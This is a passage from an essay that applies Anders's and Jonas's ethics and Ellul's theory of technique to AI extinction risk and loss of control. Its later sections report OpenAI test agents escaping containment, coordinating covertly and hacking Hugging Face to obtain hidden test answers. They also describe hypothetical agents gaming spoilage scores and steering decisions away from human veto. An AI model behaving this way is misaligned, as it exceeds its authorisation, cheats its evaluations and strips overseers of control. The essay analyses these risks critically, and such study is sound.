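Laboratory staff are a stricter test, since they know the technology and could act. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the two put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. These people are not blind to the danger in any ordinary sense. Coxon acted on what he knew, and those who stay can argue that the work would go on without them and with less care. They may be wrong about that, but it is a reason to stay. Fear of falling behind a rival explains most of the laboratories' behaviour without assuming a failure of imagination.

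The estimate does illustrate the Promethean gap. A one-in-ten chance of killing about eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A reader can easily check the multiplication and feel nothing, and would feel no more if the answer were 80 million or eight billion.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) tested this kind of numbness in psychological experiments, reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. They asked people to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. Participants valued saving those lives more in a camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000, because they responded to the share of the camp that a programme would save.

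In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied attitudes to extinction among about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They used Derek Parfit's comparison between peace, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Participants agreed that extinction must be prevented, but most saw a bigger difference between peace and the partial catastrophe than between the partial catastrophe and extinction. They were thinking of the deaths, and killing 100% of people is not so much worse than killing 80% if only deaths count. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

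These survey results support Anders in part. He wrote that extinction also kills the people who would have come later, and even the dead, because nobody would be left to remember them. Few participants thought that far unprompted. But a sentence or two from the researchers changed many of their judgements, so their imagination was less limited than he feared. Whether the new judgements lasted or would have led anyone to act is a separate question. Jonas later tried to show that people owe something to those future generations, which a survey can't settle.

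### Whether talk of extinction hides power

Other critics think the public hears too much about extinction. Bareis and two colleagues give this view its most systematic support in a survey of 81 academic papers. They searched for the papers in September 2024, and at least two of the three read each one to see how writers define dangerous AI, how they estimate when it will come, and whether they mention the money, chips and politics it would need.

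Bareis and colleagues found many definitions that depend on AI becoming conscious or sentient, usually without an explanation of how it would. They also found many probabilities and dates, which they argue make speculation look objective and give authors the status of experts. Leggett's paper, one of the few to discuss the power of large companies, compares uncontrollable AI to the market, which it describes as a machine that already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, the return on capital. Bareis and colleagues conclude that extinction scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to futures that politicians should prioritise.

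The reviewers' complaint about consciousness is sound, because an AI system needs only capabilities and a harmful aim to be dangerous. But this also means that the weak definitions don't count against the better arguments for the risk. A paper's conclusion can also be true even if the paper doesn't discuss chips. The review gives little information about how common each fault is, mostly using terms like "many" or "a considerable proportion". The reviewers also say that the investor Marc Andreessen has helped to bring the fear of extinction into American politics, although he is one of the loudest opponents of that fear.

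Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares predictions of AI doom with religious prophecies of the end of the world, in which a time of suffering comes before paradise. He argues that the promise of a digital heaven hides present wrongs, such as face recognition that misidentifies Black people. Some writing about AI does resemble these prophecies, but the resemblance can't show that a warning is mistaken. People had prophesied the end of the world for centuries before physicists built nuclear weapons, which could bring it about.

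Both criticisms assume that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 participants who read different news headlines. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments don't cover legislators, who have limited time and may well pass one law instead of another.

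Anders's life is a counterexample to the claim that fear of extinction conflicts with criticism of the powerful, because he talked about the end of the world in order to accuse the people who were risking it. When students opposed to nuclear weapons invited him to Berlin in February 1959, he already saw himself as the philosophical mentor of the protests that had begun the year before, as Pollmann describes in *The Second Death*. Van Munster and Sylvest stress that he wanted to make readers aware of the power relations behind nuclear technology.

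Still, Anders gave critics like Dawsey room to object. He thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, since the bomb would kill both classes. Extinction by AI would also kill everyone, but until then the owners of the laboratories collect the profits while everyone shares the risk. The 2023 statement hid this inequality by leaving it out.

Anders was also suspicious of protest. He wrote to Hannah Arendt that "protesting is the praying of today", meaning that people do it instead of acting. Most signatories of the statement could do little more than lend their names, but Altman and Hassabis ran two of the companies in question and could have added what those companies would refuse to build.

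## 1979 to 2026: Jonas's ethics of responsibility and the wager on advanced AI

Anders wanted people to feel how terrible extinction would be. His friend Jonas concluded that, because of this, nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, however good the odds. Campaigners who want to pause AI development now argue in much the same way, though they seldom mention him.

### The imperative of responsibility

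Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that earlier moral rules were made for people who share the same present. A person can love her neighbour or deal honestly with a customer only while both of them are alive. People also thought they could do nature no lasting harm, so they saw no need for moral rules to protect it. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, for example, the Earth stays "unwearied" though people plough it year after year.

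Modern technology can harm people who will be born centuries from now. Its effects also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that the previous one has changed and that nobody has faced before.

Jonas thought even Immanuel Kant's test of right action did not work here. Kant asked whether a person could want everybody to follow her rule without contradicting herself. Someone who makes false promises fails the test, because if everybody made them, nobody would believe a promise. But a generation that ruined the Earth for its own pleasure could pass it, because the idea that humanity will one day end is not contradictory.

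Jonas proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also stated it negatively, as a duty not to destroy the future possibility of such life, or more simply as "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He addressed it to governments more than to individuals, since few private choices have effects on that scale.

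A government that wants to follow Jonas's imperative of responsibility has to know what its actions will do, but he held that this knowledge always lags behind the power to act. He concluded that ignorance of the consequences is itself a reason for restraint. AI laboratories are a clear case of this lag, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

### Two uses of fear

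The heuristics of fear, which Jonas added in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, has two uses that readers often confuse. The first is to find out what people value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want", he wrote, and he gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example of a novel that can teach this. Suppose a reader imagines a country where AI agents run every public office well but no voter can understand their decisions. If she recoils, she has learned that she values self-government as well as good results, and she can learn this even if no such country will ever exist.

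The second use is to guide decisions. When forecasts conflict and everything is at stake, people should act on the bad one. For this use the forecast does have to be credible, and Jonas distinguished well-grounded possibilities of disaster from "mere fearful fantasies".

Jonas didn't think the right kind of fear comes naturally. Dinneen's *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014) explains that he expected ordinary fear of death to be the main deterrent to nuclear war. He worried more about slow catastrophes that would harm people not yet born, and he thought the living had a duty to imagine these and let themselves be frightened.

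The last step in Jonas's argument is his ban on gambling with humanity. In the section of *The Imperative of Responsibility* on the wager in human action, he accepts that almost everything people do is a bet that affects somebody else. A statesman may even risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to make a tolerable life better. Jonas thought that most great technological risks are of this second sort, and he concluded that "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" may never be a stake.

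### A 1% chance of extinction

The usual alternative is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose a company has an AI model that will give everybody alive five more years of healthy life, but has a 1% chance of killing them all. Those eight billion people have perhaps 40 years left on average.

Expected gain = 0.99 × 8 billion × 5 = 39.6 billion years of life

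Expected loss = 0.01 × 8 billion × 40 = 3.2 billion years of life

The expected gain is about twelve times the expected loss, so a company that maximises expected value releases the model. It would withhold the model only if the risk exceeded 5 ÷ (40 + 5), or about 11%. Jonas would refuse to release it at 11%, at 1%, or at any lower risk supported by good grounds.

Calculations over longer periods include future people. The table assumes that, without the catastrophe, the population would stay at eight billion for another 10,000 years and each person would live for 80 years.

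| Who counts | Risk at which expected value changes from release to refusal | Expected value at a 1% risk | Jonas at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 11% | Release | Refuse |
| Future people too, but only the living gain | 0.05% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Future people too, and all of them gain five years | 5.9% | Release | Refuse |

Counting future generations therefore isn't enough to reach Jonas's answer, because it increases a lasting benefit as well as the loss. The calculation is also unstable. Carlsmith's published estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 5%, just under the threshold in the last row, and his later estimate of more than 10% is well over it. A government that followed the table would have reversed its policy because one philosopher revised his estimate.

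The company can also wait. If ten more years of safety research would halve the risk, then in the last row the delay loses very roughly five billion years of life and saves an expected 400 billion. Bostrom made this kind of argument in 2003, and on this point expected-value reasoning and Jonas's ethics both favor waiting.

Jonas's rule also looks better when the gamble repeats. If companies release 69 such models, each with an independent 1% risk of human extinction, the chance that humanity survives them all is 0.99^69, or about one half, even though each release would look like a good bet by itself.

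Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a draft paper mostly about climate change, defends Jonas on grounds that a believer in expected value can accept. The paper first shows that it can make sense to act on a theory that one thinks is probably wrong. One adviser tells a homeowner that her chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000, and another says 1 in 1,000. She gives the first a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. Insurance that would be worth $500,000 to her after a fire costs $200. On the first adviser's figure it is worth only about $50, but when she weights both figures it is worth about $230, so she should buy it. Jonas likewise told people how to act under a threat, without telling them to believe that the worst would happen.

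Rendall then rejects the idea, which Jonas sometimes comes close to, that extinction is an infinite loss. Any probability of an infinite loss, however small, is an infinite expected loss. Since almost any action, including doing nothing, could conceivably lead to extinction, the rule would forbid everything. Rendall's example is that television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens. If the loss is enormous but finite, probabilities matter again. Rendall thinks governments should then rule out the few gambles with a well-understood route to disaster, because following a good rule often gives better results than calculating each time.

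This is the most defensible version of Jonas's rule, but it is no longer absolute. A company with excellent evidence that its gamble was good would have a reason to break the rule, though nobody has such evidence about advanced AI.

### When refusing is also a risk

Steven Grosby makes the strongest objection to Jonas in his review essay *The Planetary Moralist*. Nature has wiped out most of the species that ever lived and could wipe out ours, so Grosby argues that people who want human life to last should develop the technology to survive a disaster. The same argument could apply to AI, which might help to stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid.

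The low risk of human extinction from natural disasters supports Jonas. Our species is around 300,000 years old. If nature had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of surviving 3,000 centuries would be less than one in a trillion. The natural risk must therefore be far below 1% a century, and avoiding it does not justify accepting a 1% risk from AI this decade.

The objection is much stronger for dangers people have created. Rendall cites an estimate from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, of a 10% chance of extinction per century. If an AI system would cut that to 5% but add a 1% risk of its own, refusing it would be the bigger gamble. Using it would still be a gamble, though, so a rule against gambling with humanity gives no way to choose between the two.

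Jonas allowed people to risk everything only when the aim was to prevent destruction. A company that relies on this exception has to show that its system is needed for that purpose and that nothing safer would do. A program that designs vaccines might meet both conditions, but a general agent that the company sells to write software and also expects to be useful against pandemics probably would not.

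Jonas offers much less guidance to a government that fears a rival. Such a government might believe that it can build advanced AI with a 1% risk and that its rival, left alone, will build it with a 5% risk. Both forecasts are bad, and the government can't act on the worse one without taking the gamble itself. Jonas's rule works only if everyone who could take the gamble follows it, so Dafoe's account of competition matters more here than Jonas's writing on fear.

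Jonas's own forecasting also gives reason for caution. He expected population growth to bring a catastrophe of "enormous proportions", but Grosby points out that forty years later there were three billion more people, with a higher standard of living than ever before. A government that had acted on this bad forecast might have restricted how many children people could have, which would itself have attacked what Jonas called the image of man.

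### Why there should be people

Longtermists and Jonas both want humanity to survive, but for different reasons. A longtermist usually points to the huge number of good lives that extinction would prevent. For Jonas, the quality of those lives was secondary. He argued that people are the only beings known to be capable of responsibility, so their first responsibility is to ensure that such beings continue to exist. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes his claim that humanity's existence "comes first, whether deserved on its past record" or not. Jonas also held that future people have a duty to be truly human, and that the living must not take away their capacity to fulfil it.

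*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches, taking from Jonas the reason to secure a human future and from Derek Parfit the logical tools for thinking about it. The combination works when the question is whether to prevent extinction, but Jonas and the longtermists reach different conclusions in other cases. A million people living modestly for ever would satisfy Jonas, while many longtermists would regard that as a terrible waste of humanity's potential. If the future held far more misery than happiness, a longtermist might think extinction the lesser evil, but Jonas said that humanity ought to go on even then.

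Jonas argued that a world in which anything can have value is better than one in which nothing can. This is hard to accept, because a world full of suffering contains a great deal of value of the wrong kind. His other starting point is more persuasive. A newborn baby's need puts an obligation on whoever is there, without any calculation of how happy the baby will be. Parents know this kind of responsibility first-hand, and it moves people more than very large numbers do. But the baby already exists and future generations don't, so the example explains why people might care about their descendants better than it proves that those descendants ought to exist.

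The difference matters most for the idea that AI systems could be humanity's heirs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children". If machines could have richer and happier lives than people, someone who cares only about total welfare would have a reason to welcome them as our replacements.

The words "genuine human life" rule out replacing humans with machines, but Jonas's reason for them might not. If what matters is that somebody can be responsible, a responsible machine would seem to be enough. He could have replied that a thing without needs has nothing to lose and so can't care about anything, as he had argued about torpedoes. He also thought that humanity depends on birth and death, because each child sees the world for the first time and asks questions that older people have stopped asking. Copies of a trained model are not newcomers in this sense, however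 many a company makes.

Neither reply would exclude a future machine that had needs and grew up. Jonas's rule about gambling gives a better answer. Nobody can yet tell whether a machine is conscious or can be responsible, so anyone who replaced people with machines would be staking everything on a guess. An expected-value calculation could still favor doing so. If there were a 10% chance that the machines' lives counted, and there were a thousand times as many of them as of us, replacing humanity would look a hundred times better than keeping it. That result is a good reason to distrust expected value on this question.

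### Precaution and European law

The precautionary principle holds that governments shouldn't wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. German air-pollution law required precaution, *Vorsorge*, in 1974, five years before Jonas's book came out, though many writers credit the principle to him. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, reports that the book sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany and lists the principle among the terms it gave to public debate. Bertrand Guillaume, in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019), notes that Jonas never used the legal term, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and wrote of *Vorsicht*, ordinary caution.

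The two ideas also differ in content. Under the precautionary principle, a government takes provisional measures, weighs their cost and revises them as scientists learn more. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, and the duty he stated was absolute. Guillaume thinks the legal principle is too weak for the dangers it addresses, but admits that Jonas's version is hard to fit into democratic procedures. Jonas mainly gave the precautionary principle a philosophical defence and a large readership.

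The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly follows ordinary risk management. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to expected value. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, have to identify the dangers, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas Jonas's rule allows no remaining risk where humanity is at stake.

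One part of the Act is more precautionary. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, before anyone has shown that the model does harm. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to stop. The Act bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, but it does so to protect people's rights, not to prevent extinction.

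*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further than the Act. It argues that, given the threat of extinction by AI, the precautionary principle in international law and the human right to life oblige states to regulate. That is closer to Jonas's position, although a duty to regulate is much weaker than a duty to refuse.

### Tyranny and the useful lie

Jonas doubted that democracies could protect people who don't yet exist. "The non-existent has no lobby", he wrote in 1972, "and the unborn are powerless." In the book he considered what might be necessary if voters refused to live more modestly. He discussed the advantages of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" and wondered whether a modified Marxist government might be better than a liberal one at imposing sacrifices. He also raised the possibility of mass deception, like the "noble lie" that Plato's rulers tell their citizens.

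The historian Richard Wolin and others have accused Jonas of favouring dictatorship. Dinneen reviews the charge and reads Jonas's passages on tyranny as another use of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten people into acting while they could still choose. Dinneen points out that Jonas also examined how real communist states behaved, and called it "the better hope" that the grim truth might inspire people without any lie. Franzini Tibaldeo likewise calls the remarks provocative and says Jonas mentioned tyranny only as something to avoid.

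This defence works fairly well for tyranny, since Jonas wrote that he wanted change "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". It works less well for the lie, because Jonas suggested that advocates of deception should teach it in secret, and someone warning against deception has no reason to suggest that. He also wrote that "only an elite" could take on this kind of responsibility for the future, which isn't phrased as a warning. The fairest verdict is that he regarded both tyranny and deception as last resorts and didn't rule them out.

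Others face the same problem. In 2019 Bostrom argued that if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing them from doing so might take extremely thorough surveillance. A government that wanted to stop everyone from training dangerous AI would have to watch at least the large computing centres, and perhaps much more as training became cheaper.

German courts have since shown a way to represent the unborn without lying to voters or suspending elections. Germany wrote responsibility for future generations into its constitution in 1994, a year after Jonas died. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court found part of a climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden to later years. The people who brought the case were alive, many of them young, so the court didn't have to decide what it owed to people who might never be born.

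### Calls for a pause

The open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models follows Jonas's argument closely without naming him. It asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It called on laboratories to develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which puts the burden of proof on the builders, as Jonas did. It also asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, a question that goes beyond survival to what he called the essence of man. In October 2025 another public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and strong public support for building it.

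Both texts allow development to resume when researchers know more, which makes them closer to the precautionary principle than to Jonas. The demand for public support is also the opposite of a noble lie. Some of the best-known advocates of a ban don't need Jonas's rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and at those odds an expected-value calculation leads to the same conclusion as his rule. The rule matters most to people who put the risk at 1% or 5% and still think that nobody has the right to take it.

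Jonas thought the effects of private conduct were too small for it to come under his imperative, but a few private laboratories may now be able to affect everyone. The 2023 letter first asked the laboratories to pause training, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't. The leading laboratories went on training larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium.

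## 2025 and 2026: loss of control to AI agents or to a system no one steers

OpenAI was one of the laboratories that carried on. In July 2026, while it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, its agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI safety researchers had long expected something like this, a capable system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend.

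Other writers fear that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if every AI agent did exactly what its owner asked, because competition would keep rewarding whoever handed over more decisions to AI. Ellul and Mumford wrote about something very similar, though these writers seldom mention either of them.

### Agents that broke out of a test

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to press reports in July, the agents were trying to get hidden answers to the test.

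Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked experts whether the agents had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thought not, because OpenAI had set them a task and they had cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, thought they had, because they had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended and hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish a test. Both were describing the same behaviour, and neither claimed that the agents had become malicious. Jonas would have denied that the agents had any purpose of their own, but they could hack Hugging Face without one.

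The damage was limited, and OpenAI eventually stopped the agents, so the loss of control was temporary. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers nonetheless regard the incident as the first real case of its kind. To see everything the models could do, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how released models behave, but better evidence about containment, which is nearly all a laboratory can rely on when it turns down a model's safeguards for a test.

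In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. That report makes it less likely that the attack was the last warning, but also suggests that people can get used to warnings.

### Six claims about institutions and labour

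Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case that people could lose control without any such breakout. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. They build it from six claims.

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
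2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they supply the work and thought without which the systems would stop.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, people lose much of their influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
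6. If all these systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas wanted wages, and she can pay for it because somebody else wanted her work. For over a century, payments for labour have been around 60% of US output. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose the wages that give businesses a reason to sell to them.

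Governments have also needed people. They extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which rely less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They apply the same argument to culture. An ideology that killed off its followers used to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that no human community could survive.

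Pensioners are a problem for this theory. They do little paid work, yet many democracies spend more on them than on any other group, largely because they vote. Perhaps a vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that today's pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. There has never been a democracy in which almost nobody's labour was needed, so history can't settle the question.

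People might not notice the change for a long time, because it could make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In their economic model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Workers would have little reason to strike while their wages were rising.

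*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, while citizens keep their votes and formal authority. People who no longer make decisions then lose the ability to make them, and that loss seems to justify removing them from the next decision as well.

### What Ellul, Mumford and Winner had already written

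*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process, which it calls the "erosion of control", as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". In this account, firms first use AI to write emails, then to run projects, departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, a firm needs more AI to keep up. Eventually a country cannot switch the systems off without cutting off its own livelihood, just as it cannot now switch off the power grid, and its people no longer have the skills to take over. Armies follow the same path because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

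The pressure behind this process is what Ellul called automatism, and its cause is Dafoe's competition mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to Ellul when they quote a 2024 article on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Unlike Ellul, the article makes this claim on the condition that states are competing.

The growing need for AI to manage AI fits what Winner, in *Autonomous Technology*, called the technological imperative, the way a technology obliges people to supply everything else it needs to work. Drivers need roads, filling stations, traffic police and insurance. An AI system that runs a supply chain needs suppliers whose records it can read, so the suppliers install AI systems of their own.

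The recent writers disagree with the older ones about who ends up with power. Ellul thinks nobody does. Mumford, who wrote that automatism and absolutism were "firmly coupled together", expected automatic machinery to strengthen a central authority. Hendrycks and colleagues think effective control would pass to the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, or that a small group of people could gain power, but stress that humans can gradually lose control without deliberate action by any AI.

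The recent writers add an argument about labour. Ellul and Mumford both described people serving a system, but made little of the protection this gave them. Ellul writes in *The Technological System* that the whole structure "cannot function without a human being" who is trained, responsible and "proof against sabotage or striking". He argues that technical society demands obedient workers because a strike would do immense damage. That potential damage also lets workers threaten to strike. Mumford's megamachine depended on its workers in this way from the start, and the recent writers explain what people would lose if AI ended that dependence.

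Kulveit and colleagues also explain why a government might welcome the change. They say that AI officials, if those in charge could control them, would not take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. The same officials would therefore appeal both to a reformer who wants to end corruption and to a tyrant who wants obedience.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

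Most definitions of loss of control concern control of an AI system, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people can do. Someone is in control if she can set goals that she could plausibly attain and that wouldn't come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. A farmer with a good harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, so on this definition he isn't fully in control, however well he manages his fields.

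Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. People must be able to set and revise their goals. They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, an idea that goes back to Wiener's cybernetics. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the goals of an organisation's parts must agree well enough for it to function.

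Chin and colleagues use the flooding of courts with fake evidence, and of journals with fake articles, to show that people can lose control without any AI system escaping or gaining power, and with systems far below superintelligence. Suppose a court's experts can examine 20 doubtful recordings a week and usually receive 15. If cheap AI tools raise the number they receive to 100, most fakes will go unexamined, and lack of capacity alone will keep the court from reliably reaching verdicts on true evidence.

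The definition covers the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the slow dependence that Ellul worried about. To apply it, people must say who has lost control, and of what. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI lost control of a test, but its managers still controlled the company.

But it also covers much else. A snowstorm that keeps a commuter from reaching her office takes away her control too, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed. Someone who wants to know whether AI brings a new danger therefore has to ask how large the loss is and whether people can reverse it.

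Winner's reverse adaptation raises a harder problem. A school that sets only the essays its software can mark always reaches its goals, so it appears to be in control. Chin and colleagues list the replacement of productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control, but applying this requires a standard for which goals are worth having, and a definition based on reaching goals can't supply one. Heystee's use of Ellul ran into the same difficulty.

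### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, companies use their power to gain more while the public looks on. Jedlička thinks people would resist much more. He calls such scenarios technological determinism, the charge that historians and sociologists once brought against Ellul, and cites Winner's book for the idea of technology as an autonomous force.

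Jedlička takes his historical examples from England, where textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. His present-day examples are hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and unions that bargain over AI. He expects some people to depend on the AI industry for their living and others to lose their work or independence to it, and he imagines the two groups as hostile blocs of "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". People may revolt before the technology matures, because they expect it to mature. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in society brought about by the approach of very powerful AI, and points out that it might prevent such AI from arriving. Europe, China and the United States would also respond differently, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

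Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early, though Jedlička is right that they say little about how a conflict would go. They also propose measures to prevent the outcome they describe, which they would have no reason to do if they were determinists.

The deepest reply is that the protesters' power comes from employers needing their work. In 2023 Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months, because the studios needed scripts and could not yet get good ones elsewhere. A strike by people whose work a machine does equally well costs the employer nothing. The Luddites lost even though the mills still needed workers, after the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers did better, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm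 and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

This reply leaves much of the objection unanswered. If people's power comes from their work, they still have plenty of power now, and those who resist early may succeed where later protesters would fail. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI threatens this time are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. A theory that includes resistance would therefore need to specify when events happen, especially whether strikes come before or after employers can do without the strikers, and none of these authors does so.

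### A wholesaler hands over its buying

An example with invented figures can connect these accounts. A food wholesaler sells $200 million of food a year to shops and school kitchens and makes a 2% profit, or $4 million. Its 40 buyers cost $60,000 each, or $2.4 million in total. The wholesaler first gives them AI assistants. Sharma and colleagues expect this stage to matter because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone well before independent agents do, and may already make choices that people alone would not have made. The wholesaler then lets agents do the buying themselves.

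Keeping its buyers costs a wholesaler only 1.2% of sales. But if rivals dismiss theirs and cut prices by 1.2%, a wholesaler that keeps its buyers and matches those prices loses 60% of its profit. If the law instead requires every wholesaler to keep enough buyers to manage without agents, they can all raise prices together, and a $50 order costs about 60 cents more.

| | Strong competition | Competition restrained by the law |
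|---|---|---|
| **Aligned agents** | The agents buy good food cheaply. The firm dismisses its buyers, and after some years nobody there could replace the agents. | The agents buy good food cheaply. Buyers stay in practice and can take over. |
| **Misaligned agents** | The agents learn to prefer suppliers that hide spoiled food, because managers score them on recorded spoilage. Nobody notices until children fall ill. | The agents learn the same trick. A buyer sees mouldy fruit in the warehouse and switches them off. |

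None of the six critics wrote about AI agents, so their entries in the next table are extrapolations from their arguments.

| Writer or account | What to expect at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Agentic account, as in Carlsmith | Serious harm comes from misaligned agents. If they are capable enough to deceive the buyers, restraining competition won't be sufficient. |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Under strong competition people lose influence even with aligned agents. The law helps for a while, but firms look for ways round it. |
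| Hendrycks and colleagues | Competition makes the firm dependent, and in time the agents hold effective control. |
| Ellul | The firm becomes dependent in all four cases, because managers will go on choosing the most efficient method. |
| Mumford | Cheap food keeps customers content while power moves to the centre of the system. |
| Weizenbaum | When the firm drops a farm, nobody can explain the decision or answer for it. |
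| Anders | The managers are relieved to have the agents to blame. |
| Jonas | The managers remain responsible, because the agents have no purposes. Nobody may stake a whole people's food supply on them. |
| Heidegger | Farms, buyers and fruit all count as stock, whichever case applies. |

The accounts differ most over aligned agents under strong competition. An engineer who worries only about misalignment would see a success, since the agents do what the firm wants. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as the central case, because institutions can drift away from people's interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. According to The New Atlantis, Ellul's paper for the 1962 meeting in Santa Barbara dismayed experts who hoped to bring technology under rational control. He doubted that managing each machine well would amount to managing the whole, and the wholesaler's managers,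 who run their agents well, are an example.

Ellul is less helpful on misaligned agents under strong competition. He expected people to serve technique willingly and dismissed stories of computers that turn on their users, so nothing in his theory would lead a manager to look for agents that game their scores. Weizenbaum is more helpful here because he described programs that nobody understood.

Real agents may not fit neatly into the table's two rows. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI system can erode people's power to overrule it without having a misaligned final goal. Suppose the wholesaler's agents do pursue good, cheap food. The firm pays a little more or waits a little longer every time a buyer overrules them. An agent that considers only food and money therefore has a reason to bring fewer decisions to the buyers' attention. The buyers would then lose control to agents that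 share their goal.

### What would tell the accounts apart

The most informative test is what happens when people try to take a decision back. If the wholesaler orders its agents to stop and they carry on, hide what they are doing or copy themselves elsewhere, the fault lies in the agents. If they stop at once but the firm restarts them within a week because it can't fill its shelves without them, it has become dependent on machines that obey it. Winner's proposal that people occasionally disconnect a system to see how far they rely on it would therefore serve as an experiment. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went where nobody had authorized them to go, which supports the agentic account but isn't evidence against the systemic one, since that concerns a different process.

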